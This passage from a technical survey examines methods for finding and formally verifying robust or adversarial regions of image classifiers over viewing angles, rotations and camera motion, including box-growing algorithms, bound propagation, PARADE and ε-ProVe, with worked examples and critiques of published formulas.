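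∂L/∂b₁ ≈ (r₂/2) [(1 + α)((1 + α/2) S_B + (α/2) S_A) − 2S_b],

and the other three bounds follow by symmetry. The white-box update for b₁ uses S_b, the sum at the left-hand corners and the slopes of f at the right-hand corners.

Because the update for b₁ contains the factor r₂, a square of side r on a plateau of height c grows by 2η(c − λ)r per naive step, and the size penalty no longer fixes a width. Area and penalty both grow with the square of r, so the same one dominates at every size. The square keeps growing if c is above λ and shrinks to nothing if c is below λ. With c = 1 and λ = 0.1, the side grows by 18% per step. The black-box square grows by 2η(2 − (1 + α)²), which is also about 18%. A side of 1° passes 360° within 36 steps if the plateau is large enough, and the published listings contain no instruction to stop at the edge of the semantic space.

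Growing equally in both directions also affects the shape of the box. Hamdi and Ghanem remark that most of the regions they found are squares that look like rectangles because of the scales of their plots. The starting box is a square and stays one on a plateau, so the squares reflect the algorithm at least as much as the classifier. Other boxes around the same point may be just as valid. *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) defines a robustness hyperrectangle as a box around an input within which the classifier is robust, and notes that, unlike the largest equal-sided box, it is not unique. In an L-shaped region with u₀ in the corner, a different such box extends along each arm.

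Another version in the supplement applies the trapezoid rule to the area and then differentiates. In one dimension and without the size penalty, b then moves at the rate (f(a) + f(b))/2 + (w/2) f′(b). On the 40° plateau with 16° slopes, this rate is 1 − 20/16 = −0.25 as soon as b reaches the slope, so the interval stops at the end of the plateau instead of growing to 72°. Hamdi and Ghanem seem to count this version among their unsuccessful formulations, but they report no results for it.

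### Any number of parameters

In n dimensions a box has 2ⁿ corners, and each of its 2n faces has half of them. The trapezoid rule estimates the integral of f over a face as the face's volume times the average of f at its corners. If Fᵢ⁻ and Fᵢ⁺ are these estimates for the lower and upper faces in direction i, the naive updates are

∂L/∂aᵢ ≈ Fᵢ⁻ − λrᵢ and ∂L/∂bᵢ ≈ −Fᵢ⁺ + λrᵢ.

Hamdi and Ghanem print the penalty terms with the opposite signs, +λrᵢ for the lower bound and −λrᵢ for the upper, in both the paper and its supplement. The correct signs follow from the penalty (λ/2)Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)², whose derivative is −λ(bᵢ − aᵢ) with respect to aᵢ and +λ(bᵢ − aᵢ) with respect to bᵢ. With the printed signs, the penalty makes gradient descent push both bounds outward faster as the box grows, which speeds up the divergence it should prevent. Their formulas for one and two dimensions have the correct signs,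 and the experiments had at most two parameters, so the error may not have affected them. The algorithm listings also misprint the side lengths as a − b instead of b − a, and they start the upper bound below u₀ instead of above it.

Step size becomes a serious problem as n grows, because each update scales with the volume of a face, which is rⁿ⁻¹ for a cube with side r. With eight parameters and f = 1, each black-box bound moves about 0.0004 units per step when the side is 0.5, and more than 500,000 units when the side is 10. Under the naive method, the cube shrinks to nothing if its side starts below about 0.68. Dividing each update by the volume of the face would make the steps behave as they do in one dimension.

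The shell's volume is (1 + α)ⁿ − 1 times that of the box, so on a plateau the black-box cube grows at a rate proportional to 2 − (1 + α)ⁿ. With α = 0.05, this rate becomes negative at n = 15 parameters, and the box shrinks even where the classifier is perfect. With a smaller α, shrinking would start at a higher number of parameters.

### Cost

Each naive step evaluates f at 2ⁿ corners, and each black-box step at 2ⁿ⁺¹. A white-box step needs 2ⁿ forward passes (ordinary runs of the network) and 2ⁿ backward passes to compute gradients. The table compares 800 steps with a grid of 180 values per parameter.

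| Parameters | Naive, forward passes | Black-box, forward passes | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 180 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 6,400 | 32,400 |
| 3 | 6,400 | 12,800 | 5.8 million |
| 8 | 204,800 | 409,600 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| 30 | 8.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹² | 4.6 × 10⁶⁷ |

With eight parameters, growing a box takes far fewer runs than mapping the whole space, but in the experiments it saved hardly any. The two-angle maps took about 4,000 runs each, and growing one black-box rectangle for 800 steps takes more runs than that. The full map would also show every other region.

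The number of forward passes in a naive step doubles with each new parameter. Hamdi and Ghanem write that their approach scales well with the number of parameters, which is true in comparison with a grid, but 30 parameters still need about a billion passes per step. At a million passes per second, one step would take 18 minutes and 800 steps would take ten days. Some of the scenes that Madan and colleagues rendered have even more parameters. Averaging f over 50 random points on each face would avoid the exponential growth, and 30 parameters would then need 3,000 evaluations per step.

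### Failures between the corners

Apart from the computation they require, the algorithms' main weakness is that they evaluate only the corners of the box. Suppose a classifier has f = 1 for azimuths from 30° to 70° and elevations from 0° to 40°, except in a smaller rectangle with azimuths from 55° to 67° and elevations from 16° to 24°. In that rectangle and everywhere outside the larger square, f = 0. The black-box algorithm starts at azimuth 50° and elevation 20° with a square of side 1°, and uses the published settings.

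The square grows by about 18% per step. After 22 steps its side is 37.8°, so it reaches from 31.1° to 68.9° in azimuth and contains the entire trap. By then the algorithm has evaluated f 176 times and got 1 every time. The corners miss the trap because they move only along the two diagonals through u₀, where the distances from u₀ in azimuth and elevation are equal. Every point in the trap is at least 5° from u₀ in azimuth and at most 4° in elevation. The trap takes up 6.7% of the square. The true mean of f over the square is 0.933 and the variance is 0.063, so the square fails both conditions of the average test, but the mean estimated from the corners is 1.

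At the next step, all eight corners are still on the plateau, so each side moves out by another 3.4° and the square overshoots the robust region. Its side is now 44.6°, all the corners have f = 0, and every update is zero, so the square stays the same for the remaining 777 steps. The algorithm returns this square, in which the true mean is 0.76. A different starting size would change the overshoot but would still leave the trap inside.

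The algorithms as listed would not detect this, because they run for a fixed number of steps and return the last box without computing its mean or variance. The thresholds ε_m and ε_v appear in the definition of a robust region but not in the algorithms. Computing the integrals along the sides exactly would not fully fix the problem either. The box's right-hand side would move more slowly as it crossed the trap, but the full 40° square still has a lower loss than the largest box that contains u₀ and avoids the trap. That box covers azimuths from 30° to 55° and the full 40° range of elevation.

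In one dimension, the bounds move outward through the interval in steps of at most 0.2° for a black-box bound and 0.1° for a naive bound. Neither can jump over a stretch of zero confidence wider than its step, so the algorithm evaluates f inside the stretch and growth stops. A bound can still pass through a shallower failure, such as a long dip to 0.3, if the confidence recovers gradually. With two or more parameters, the faces of the box move outward in the same way, but the algorithm evaluates f only at their corners.

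### Checking the interior

Testing random points inside the box would supply the missing check. If 100 points are drawn uniformly at random from the 37.8° square, the chance that all of them miss the trap is about 0.1%. The same points can be used to estimate the mean and variance, so an algorithm could test both conditions every few steps and undo the last step if either fails. For any number of parameters, 299 points give a 95% chance of hitting a failure region that fills 1% of the box.

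Random points do poorly on failures that require an extreme value of every parameter at once. *Why does Monte Carlo fail to work properly in high-dimensional optimization problems?* (2016) calculates how many random points in a cube are needed to get close to the maximum of a linear function. If the function depends on one coordinate, 59 points give a 95% chance of coming within 10% of the maximum, whatever the dimension. If all coordinates count equally, the paper's formula gives about 184 million points for the same result in eight dimensions. The maximum of such a function lies at a corner, where Hamdi and Ghanem's algorithms evaluate f, so a good check would combine corners with interior points.

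The points need not be sampled uniformly. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024) tests whether an explanation of a model's output remains accurate throughout a region, and compares uniform sampling with an adaptive strategy that makes more queries in the region's more promising parts. For a box of viewing angles, those would be the parts around the lowest confidence found so far. Even so, sampling can only show that a large failure is unlikely. *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle guided Numerical Optimization* (2023) also enlarges regions by numerical optimisation, but uses a verifier to confirm that each candidate is robust.

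## Proving that every point in a box is robust or adversarial

Sampling cannot prove that a whole box is robust or adversarial, because a failure can lie between the sampled points, however many there are. A verifier covers every point by propagating the box's bounds through the network layer by layer, which gives a range for each label's score. If the bottom of the target label's range is above the top of every other label's range, the network assigns the target label throughout the box. The target label is the true class for a robust box and one particular wrong label for an adversarial box.

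These ranges are usually wider than necessary. A verifier that succeeds has still proved its statement, but one that fails has not shown that the box contains a mistake, because the ranges may be too loose.

### A network with two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two ReLU units

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and two labels with the scores s_A = 1 − h₁ and s_B = h₂. The network answers A wherever the margin s_A − s_B = 1 − h₁ − h₂ is positive. At the origin the margin is 1. The aim is to find how large a square |x₁| ≤ r, |x₂| ≤ r can be if the answer is to stay A everywhere in it.

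With two units, we can find the exact limit by checking four cases. The sum h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁ if both units are positive, x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ if only one is, and 0 if neither is. The sum therefore never exceeds 2r in the square, and it reaches 2r at (r, 0). The answer is A throughout the square if r is below 1/2.

Interval bound propagation gives a smaller limit. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between −2r and 2r, h₁ lies between 0 and 2r, and so does h₂. Hence s_A is at least 1 − 2r and s_B is at most 2r, and the proof succeeds only if 1 − 2r > 2r, which means r < 1/4. The limit is smaller because h₁ can reach 2r only when x₂ = r, and h₂ only when x₂ = −r, but separate intervals for h₁ and h₂ ignore that both units depend on the same x₂.

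Linear bound propagation keeps that dependence. If the input z of a ReLU unit ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU curve lies on or above it:

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here l = −2r and u = 2r, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + r and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + r. Adding the two bounds cancels x₂ and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2r ≤ 3r. The proof now succeeds for r < 1/3.

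| Method | Limit on r | Area of the square | Share of the true square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1/4 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Linear bounds | 1/3 | 0.44 | 44% |
| Exact | 1/2 | 1 | 100% |

Loose bounds can also change the shape of the proved box, so its shape depends on the verifier as well as the network. If the two half-sides ε₁ and ε₂ may differ, the linear proof works when 2ε₁ + ε₂ < 1. The largest such box has ε₁ = 1/4 and ε₂ = 1/2, whereas the largest box around the origin in which the answer really is A is a square.

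One way to recover the lost area is to split the box and prove each part separately. Cutting the square in half at x₁ = 0 raises the limit for linear bounds from 1/3 to 3/8. The other is to split the units into their positive and zero cases, as in the exact calculation, but each undecided unit doubles the number of cases, so a hundred undecided units give about 10³⁰ cases. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) describes exact methods of this kind as limited to small networks. The leading verifiers use branch and bound, which tries loose bounds first and splits only where they fail.

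### Enlarging a robust box

Liu and colleagues turned such bounds into a search for the largest provable box around an image. Let εⱼ be the half-side for pixel j, c the true class, l_c the verifier's lower bound on the score of c, and u_k its upper bound on the score of another label k. Their problem is to

maximise Σ log εⱼ subject to l_c − u_k ≥ δ for every k other than c,

where δ is a small positive number. Maximising the sum of the logarithms maximises the volume. The logarithms also avoid a practical difficulty: the product of 784 half-sides of 0.03 is about 10⁻¹¹⁹⁴, which is too small for a computer's standard number formats.

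The bounds l_c and u_k depend on all the half-sides. Liu and colleagues compute them with both intervals and linear bounds and keep the tighter result for each neuron. Neither method always gives the tighter bound. Intervals treat each ReLU exactly but don't track how neurons depend on each other, so they do relatively well in networks with few or very narrow layers. Linear bounds usually do better elsewhere, but for N layers of n neurons, their number of operations grows like N²n³, compared with Nn² for intervals.

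The constraint compares scores that the verifier has bounded separately. In the two-neuron network, x₂ cancels only when we bound the difference of the scores as a single expression, so with this constraint we could prove no larger a square than with intervals, which require r < 1/4.

To solve the problem, Liu and colleagues use the augmented Lagrangian method, which replaces each constraint with an adjustable price for breaking it. Write v_k = l_c − u_k − δ for the room left in constraint k, p_k for its price (initially 0) and ρ for a positive weight. Each round has three steps:

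1. With the prices fixed, use gradient descent to find half-sides that minimise −Σ log εⱼ + (1/2ρ) Σ max(0, p_k − ρv_k)², where the second sum runs over the rival labels.
2. Replace each price p_k with max(0, p_k − ρv_k).
3. Keep ρ or increase it, and start the next round.

If the box is too large for rival class k, v_k is negative, the multiplier rises, and the next round gives a smaller box. If the constraint has slack, the multiplier falls towards zero. Penalising violations without multipliers would require ρ to grow without limit, which makes gradient descent unstable.

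After the last round, the constraints may still be slightly violated, so the algorithm multiplies every half-side by 0.99 until they all hold. This loop must end if the true class leads by more than δ at the image itself, because the ranges converge to the actual scores as the box shrinks. Each multiplication shortens every side by 1%, which reduces the volume of a 784-dimensional box to about 0.04% of its previous value. The final box comes with a proof, but gradient descent can settle in a local optimum, so a larger provable box may exist.

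### Shrinking an adversarial box

An adversarial box needs a different starting point. It cannot contain the original image, and a box centred on one adversarial example may have almost no room to grow if the example lies at the edge of the failure. PARADE, the method of Dimitrov and colleagues, works from the outside inwards:

1. Run attacks on an image, keep the successful ones that produce the same wrong label, and draw the smallest box around them. For pixel changes, the attacks supply 5,000 examples.
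2. Ask the verifier for a linear function L(x) = a·x + b that, everywhere in the box, is at most the wrong label's lead over its closest rival.
3. Find the lowest value of L in the box by taking the lower bound of every coordinate with a positive coefficient and the upper bound of every coordinate with a negative one. If this value is not negative, the box is proved and the search ends.
4. Otherwise, call the lowest value −e. Choose a smaller box inside the current one on which L is at least −ce, where c is a number from 0 up to but not including 1.
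5. Return to step 2 with the smaller box.

With c = 0, a single cut would be enough for a proof, but it usually removes too much, because the verifier computed L for the larger box, where its bounds are loosest. In the two-neuron network, suppose that A is now the wrong label and the attacks fill the square with r = 1/2. The linear bound gives L = −x₁, whose lowest value is −1/2. Choosing c = 0 removes the half of the square with x₁ > 0. With c = 0.65, the first cut moves the right-hand side only to x₁ = 0.325. The verifier then computes a tighter function for the smaller box, and later cuts move the side to 0.248 and 0.220. The side approaches 0.207, which leaves 71% of the square.

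Dimitrov and colleagues measured the same trade-off on 46 regions of scaled and shifted MNIST digits. Raising c from 0.45 to 0.85 increased the number of proved regions from 25 to 44. The average number of rounds rose from 1.6 to 10.6 and the average time from 264 to 871 seconds.

Step 4 does not specify which sides to shorten. For pixel changes, PARADE maximises the sum of the side lengths, which is a linear program. Shortening side j by one unit raises the lowest value of L by |aⱼ|, so the program shortens the sides with the largest coefficients first, if necessary down to zero. A few influential pixels end up fixed at one value while most keep a range. A single fixed pixel makes the ordinary volume zero, so Dimitrov and colleagues measure these boxes by counting the images inside. Geometric changes have only three or four parameters, so fixing one would be a serious loss. For these changes,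 PARADE maximises the sum of the logarithms of the side lengths, using gradient steps from many starting points.

The baseline, uniform shrinking, moves every side of the box inwards by the same amount. Dimitrov and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. Each region corresponds to one image and one wrong label that the attacks reached. The last column of the table gives the 784th root of the median for MNIST and the 3,072nd root for CIFAR10.

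| Network | Neurons | Regions | Proved by uniform shrinking | Proved by PARADE | Median images per PARADE box | Values per pixel channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 × 200 | 1,610 | 53 | 41 | 53 | 10¹²¹ | 1.4 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 3,604 | 32 | 31 | 32 | 10⁴⁹⁴ | 4.3 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 48,064 | 29 | 15 | 28 | 10¹³⁷ | 1.5 |
| CIFAR10, ConvSmall | 4,852 | 44 | 28 | 44 | 10⁴⁸⁶ | 1.4 |
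| CIFAR10, ConvBig | 62,464 | 36 | 26 | 36 | 10⁵⁷³ | 1.5 |

In total, PARADE succeeded on 193 of 194 regions and uniform shrinking on 141. Success required only more than 1,000 images, and ten pixels with two possible values each already give 1,024, so the medians, which also favour PARADE, are more informative than the success rates. The median for uniform shrinking was 10³⁸⁰ images on the largest CIFAR10 network and 10⁹ on the largest MNIST network. On two of the MNIST networks, the verifier's bounds for the first box were so loose that PARADE could not converge, so Dimitrov and colleagues shrank the box uniformly before starting the main algorithm.

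PARADE was also compared with the method of Liu and colleagues, adapted to adversarial boxes. Both methods were given the same starting boxes and about 200 seconds. On a separate MNIST network, PARADE proved 84 of 84 regions, with a median size of 10¹⁸⁴ images, and the adapted method proved 76, with a median size of 10⁴⁶. Part of this gap in size may come from measuring boxes by the number of images they contain. A side shorter than one brightness step leaves its pixel only one possible value, so this measure gives a larger size to a box with some long sides and some fixed pixels than to a box with many short sides.

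PARADE can then extend a proved box to a polyhedron. It takes the flat boundaries defined by the verifier's linear functions, moves each one outwards until it no longer cuts the proved box, and uses them to trim the first box until the verifier accepts what remains. Each round requires two linear programs for every undecided neuron. The polyhedron always contains the proved box and, for the largest CIFAR10 network, holds a median of fewer than 10⁶⁵⁴ images.

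### What 10⁵⁷³ images amounts to

The number of images in a box is the product of the number of values each pixel channel can take. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 channels, so a box of 10⁵⁷³ images allows a geometric mean of about 1.54 values per channel. A box would contain almost the same number of images if 1,903 channels could each take two neighbouring values and the other 1,169 were fixed.

This reading assumes that the count uses the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file. Dimitrov and colleagues don't state the step between brightness values, but their totals are consistent with 256 levels. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, a side of 0.001 near the middle of the brightness scale would contain more than 16,000 values, and the totals would be far larger. The appendix colours each pixel by the number of values it can take. In one of its examples, the network labels a 5 as a 3 throughout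 a box of 10²⁸⁴ images, or about 2.3 values per pixel.

The attacks on this network could change a channel by at most 0.008, or two brightness steps in either direction, so each channel had at most five permitted values. Five values in each of 3,072 channels make about 10²¹⁴⁷ images, and the proved box contains a tiny fraction of them. People couldn't tell the images in the box apart. The proof shows that the failure isn't confined to one exact pattern of pixels, but the count is so large mostly because there are so many channels.

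### Ranges of rotation

To prove a statement about a range of angles, the verifier needs bounds on the pictures those angles produce. A pixel box that contains all these pictures also contains mixtures of different angles, as it did for the teapot. DeepG, a 2019 method that PARADE uses for geometric changes, bounds each pixel's value between two linear functions of the angle. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) breaks this method into three steps. Let g(θ) be the value of one pixel after rotation by θ.

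1. Compute g at a sample of angles and fit a line Aθ + B that lies on or below all the samples and as close to them as possible on average. The line may still cross the curve between samples.
2. Find a number K such that the gap g(θ) − (Aθ + B) changes by at most K per degree.
3. Divide the range into pieces of width w and compute the gap at the middle of each. No point is more than w/2 from a midpoint, so the gap is nowhere smaller than the smallest of these values minus Kw/2. Lower the line if this figure is negative.

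The same steps give a line above the curve. If K is 0.1 per degree and a 6° range is split into 600 pieces, the correction Kw/2 is 0.0005, about an eighth of a brightness step. The lines for all pixels depend on the same θ, so the verifier can express its final bound on the scores in terms of the angle, just as it could still cancel x₂ terms in the two-neuron example. With several parameters, the verifier uses planes instead of lines.

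Dimitrov and colleagues tested PARADE on nine combinations of a dataset, a network and a set of changes, such as rotation by up to 2.5° with scaling by up to 10% and a slight shear. In total, PARADE proved 356 of 392 regions. A baseline, which split the starting box more finely but did not shrink it, proved 33 and almost always took about as long or longer. The networks had been trained to be easier to certify, so the result may not carry over to ordinary ones.

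The count for geometric changes, more than 10⁵⁹⁹ images on CIFAR10, needs more caution than the one for pixel changes. A box with three geometric parameters can't produce nearly so many different images. If each of the 3,072 channels crossed all 255 brightness steps once, the crossings would divide the box into roughly 10¹⁷ pieces, each with its own image. According to the appendix, Dimitrov and colleagues count the images between DeepG's bounding planes, where each pixel can vary independently within its own gap. Nearly all of the counted images are therefore not rotated, scaled or sheared copies of the original. The proof covers them too, but their number reflects the slack in the bounds more than the extent of the failure. The ranges of angle, scale and shear would measure that extent better.

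Later methods mostly fix the range in advance and check whether the verifier can prove it robust. Cohen and colleagues replaced DeepG's repeated optimisation with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. For MNIST digits rotated by up to 30° either way, they divided the range into 1° intervals and proved the correct label for 98 of 100 test images, which is every image the network classified correctly without rotation. With 6° intervals, they proved it for 86. DeepG proved the same number of images in both cases, but with 1° intervals it took 211 seconds per image, while Cohen and colleagues' method took 0.4 seconds. The speed-up comes partly from hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. On CIFAR10, with rotations of up to 10°, both methods proved the correct label for 65 of the 74 images that the network classified correctly without rotation.

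Two other methods balance precision and speed differently. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses several lines on each side of the curve. With 6° intervals this proves 91 of the MNIST images instead of 86, but it needs an exact solver that scales poorly to large networks. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduces FGV, a verifier based on plain intervals that is less precise but fast enough to use during training. FGV works well on networks trained with it, but on a CIFAR10 network trained without it, Cohen and colleagues found that it levelled off at 23 proved images, even with intervals of 0.000002°. Their own method proved 65 with intervals of 1°.

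Larger images remain difficult to verify. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Cohen and colleagues proved robustness to rotations of up to 5° for 18 of 100 images, using a network with no special geometric training. They needed 500 intervals and about four seconds per image. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) handles popular ImageNet classifiers by searching over the few geometric parameters instead of bounding every layer. Such a search is a proof only if it uses a valid limit on how fast the network's scores can change with the parameters.

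### Camera motion

Rotating a flat picture never changes the perspective, but turning the camera does. Durand and colleagues extended the approach based on lines and corrections to such changes. If the camera turns sideways by ψ, a pixel at horizontal distance a from the centre of the new picture takes its value from distance

f × tan(ψ + arctan(a/f))

in the old one, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 100 and a turn of 5°, the centre reads from 8.7 pixels away, while a pixel at a = 50 reads from 11.4 pixels further out. The picture stretches as well as shifts.

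This formula holds for any scene if the camera only turns on the spot. If the camera also moves, nearby objects shift relative to distant ones, and Durand and colleagues have to assume a flat scene such as a road sign or a runway. Their method can't certify a box of azimuths for a teapot, because the camera moves around the pot and reveals surfaces missing from the first picture.

They tested networks from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, on 100 images per dataset. The share of MNIST images with a proof fell quickly as the range of sideways turns grew:

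| Range of turn | 0–1° | 0–2° | 0–3° | 0–4° | 0–5° | 0–10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

On CIFAR10, only 7% of images had a proof for the 5° range. The traffic sign checks covered six kinds of camera motion and produced no proofs, and 178 of them ran out of time. For a network that decides whether a runway is visible to a landing aircraft, 16% of test images had a proof for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% had one for turns of 1°.

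Durand and colleagues interpret these figures as weaknesses of the networks. They may be right, but a proof can also fail when the network classifies every view correctly, because the bounds loosen as the range grows. Cohen and colleagues' MNIST rate rose from 86% to 98% when they used shorter intervals on the same network. Dividing the 5° range into five parts might likewise allow proofs for some of the images that were proved at 1° but not at 5°. Finding a misclassified view for each unproved image would distinguish the two explanations.

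Scenes with depth require bounds on the renderer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the MetaRoom benchmark, which uses a dense cloud of measured points to render indoor objects from nearby camera positions. The networks have four or six layers and take colour pictures of 32 by 56 pixels. The permitted camera motions are tiny, for example 0.01 mm forwards or backwards, or a turn of 0.00025° either way. The 40° range of azimuths used earlier is 80,000 times as wide as this range of turns.

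*Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes bounds on every picture that a camera could take over a continuous range of positions. It represents the scene by Gaussian splats, a large number of soft coloured blobs, and bounds each operation of the renderer in turn. One example covers a sideways shift of 10 cm. When the camera position is uncertain, so is which blobs hide which, and allowing for every possible depth order widens the bounds. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) also bounds all the pictures possible from an uncertain camera position, but uses the bounds to prove, from a picture, where a landing aircraft's camera can be. A verifier for classifiers could take either kind of bounds as its input, and a proof for a box of viewing angles around a solid object would need bounds like these.

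### Changes described in words

The vision-language method of Yang and colleagues, which turns part of a picture's vector towards a phrase such as "triangular gyoza", avoids layer-by-layer bounds altogether. The network processes the picture and the texts once, and the proof concerns only the final comparison of vectors. Along the path, the lead of label c over label k is

A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

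where A, B and C are fixed numbers for that picture and pair of labels. The lead can be zero at no more than two angles in a full turn, unless it is zero everywhere, and a formula gives them. Sorting these angles for all pairs of labels divides the path into intervals on which the prediction is constant. The intervals are exact, and the size of the network affects only the single run that produces the vectors, so Yang and colleagues could apply the method to CLIP, a widely used vision-language model.

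However, the certificate covers only vectors on the path, and no formula guarantees that a photograph of a more triangular gyoza would produce one of them. A proof about pixels or rotation angles includes the step from picture to vector, where much of the difficulty lies. Methods that certify a path through a generative model's latent code also cover that step, but they need the extra training pictures mentioned earlier.

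To allow for a mismatch, Yang and colleagues let the true vector lie anywhere within a distance d of the path. The prediction c is then safe if its lead over every other label k exceeds d × |u_c − u_k|, where u_c and u_k are the vectors of the two label texts. Since all vectors have length 1, the lead cannot exceed |u_c − u_k|, so no prediction can be proved safe once d reaches 1, the distance between two vectors 60° apart. Yang and colleagues tried a range of values for d but did not measure how large the mismatch is for real pictures. They acknowledge that the bound can become very conservative when pictures and their matching texts lie far apart.

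## Dividing a whole domain into robust and adversarial boxes

Growing or verifying a single box leaves the rest of the semantic space unexplored. Running a verifier on the whole space rarely helps, because one adversarial input makes the verdict negative for the entire region, as *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out. A network that fails on a tiny patch can get the same verdict as one that fails on half the domain.

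### The enumeration problem

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, defined a problem whose solution would distinguish such networks. Given a network, an input domain and a condition on the output, the task is to list every point in the domain where the condition holds. They call these points safe and the others unsafe. For a classifier and a range of viewing angles, the natural condition is that the true label scores higher than every other label. A box of safe points then meets the universal test for robustness, and a box of unsafe points is adversarial if the pictures still show the object.

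No known method solves this problem efficiently in every case. Even deciding whether a domain contains an unsafe point is NP-complete, as *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting the unsafe points is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are individually easy to check. The proof takes a logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₄" and builds a network with exactly one unsafe point for each choice of true and false values that satisfies the formula. A fast way to count unsafe points would therefore also be a fast way to count satisfying choices, and nobody knows how to do that.

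In a continuous domain, volume replaces the count. Adding up the volumes of a complete list of non-overlapping safe boxes gives the total safe volume, so listing the safe regions is at least as hard as measuring them, which makes the enumeration problem #P-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee even an approximate count within a constant factor.

No finite set of axis-aligned boxes can exactly fill a region with a slanted edge. Marzari and colleagues therefore look for non-overlapping boxes inside the safe set, with every side at least ε long, that leave as little of the set uncovered as possible.

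### Sampling and splitting

Their algorithm, ε-ProVe, works with a single output value that is negative exactly where the condition fails. For a classifier, this could be the true label's lead over its closest rival. The algorithm starts with the whole domain as one unclassified box and repeats these steps:

1. Take an unclassified box, draw n points from it at random and compute the output at each.
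2. If the smallest output is zero or more, file the box as safe.
3. If the largest output is negative, file the box as unsafe.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in two and return both parts to the unclassified boxes.
5. Stop when no unclassified boxes are left or when the remaining ones have shrunk to sides of length ε. Leave those out of both lists.

The output range found by sampling is usually too narrow, unlike a verifier's, so ε-ProVe may label a box safe although it contains failures. But ε-ProVe needs only output values, so it could treat a renderer and a classifier as one function, without bounds on the renderer. Marzari and colleagues did not test it on images.

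ε-ProVe easily handles the 40° square with a trap, where the box-growing algorithm failed, because random points reveal the trap at once. If ε-ProVe always halves the longer side, it first cuts at azimuth 50°, to the left of the trap, and marks the left half as safe. It keeps cutting the right half, but the cuts never fall exactly on three of the trap's four edges. With a smallest side of 0.625°, the undecided boxes along those edges cover about 20 square degrees, or 1.3% of the square.

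### What the samples guarantee

Suppose that more than a share 1 − R of a box is unsafe. Each random point is then safe with a probability below R, and all n points are safe with a probability below Rⁿ. To have confidence α that such a box will not pass, we need

1 − Rⁿ = α, or n = ln(1 − α) / ln R.

For R = α = 0.999, the formula gives 6,905 samples. With R = 0.99 and α = 0.95, it gives the earlier figure of 299 points for a failure that fills 1% of a box. Marzari and colleagues derive the formula from a 1942 theorem by Wilks on tolerance limits, which holds for any distribution of the network's outputs. A box that passes meets the fractional definition of robustness with κ = 1 − R, at confidence α.

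An adversarial region smaller than 0.1% of the box can remain. In Hamdi and Ghanem's semantic space, 0.1% is 36 square degrees, so the algorithm could label the entire space safe without violating its guarantee, even if the space contained an adversarial region of 6° by 5°. The 6,905 sampled points would all miss a region of that size only about 0.3% of the time, though. With more parameters, a region with a small share of the volume can still be wide. In eight dimensions, a cube with 0.1% of the volume spans 42% of each parameter's range.

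Each test is another chance for a bad box to pass. With a confidence of 99.9% for each of 1,000 independent tests, the guaranteed probability that none of them goes wrong is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Hashemi and colleagues describe the same problem for networks that label every pixel, where the guarantee weakens as the number of pixels grows. To keep the overall confidence at α for m boxes, each box needs a confidence of α^(1/m), and therefore

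n ≥ log_R(1 − α^(1/m)).

This correction requires relatively few extra samples because n grows only with the logarithm of m. With R = 0.995 and α = 0.999, one box needs 1,379 samples and 10,000 boxes need about 3,220 each. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500.

However, they take m to be the number of boxes that the algorithm returns. It should be the number of tests, because a bad box can pass any test, including tests of boxes that the algorithm would otherwise have split. At their settings, 3,500 samples per test are enough for about 41,600 tests. They allowed up to 18 successive splits, so there could in principle be 2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287 tests, for which about 4,000 samples per test would be enough.

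### How close the boxes come to the safe set

Filing only safe boxes as safe would be easy if the algorithm could return almost nothing, so Marzari and colleagues also prove a coverage guarantee. Write d for the number of inputs, and scale the domain so that each input runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the safe set can be divided exactly into boxes whose sides are all at least kε long, where k is at least 3. Then, with probability at least α, the returned safe boxes cover at least a share

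((k − 2)/k)ᵈ

of the safe set. The reason is that ε-ProVe's smallest boxes form a grid with spacing ε. A side of length kε may start and end partway through a grid cell, which loses at most one cell at each end and leaves (k − 2)ε. For k = 10, the guaranteed share is 64% with two inputs but only 17% with eight. For k = 100, it is 96% and 85%.

The assumption rules out a safe set made up of small, scattered pieces. Taken literally, it also rules out any set with a slanted edge, such as the diagonal strip. The proof still applies to whatever part of such a set large enough boxes can fill.

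A more serious restriction is that R must be larger than 1 − εᵈ. Otherwise, the algorithm could miss a small safe cell inside a large box and label the whole box unsafe because all its samples failed. The reported runs don't seem to meet this condition. If each split halves a box, 18 splits produce boxes with about 0.0004% of the domain's volume, far less than the 0.5% required for R = 0.995. Meeting the condition would take at least 1.8 million samples per box. The guarantee about failures inside safe boxes doesn't depend on this condition, but evidence of good coverage has to come from the experiments.

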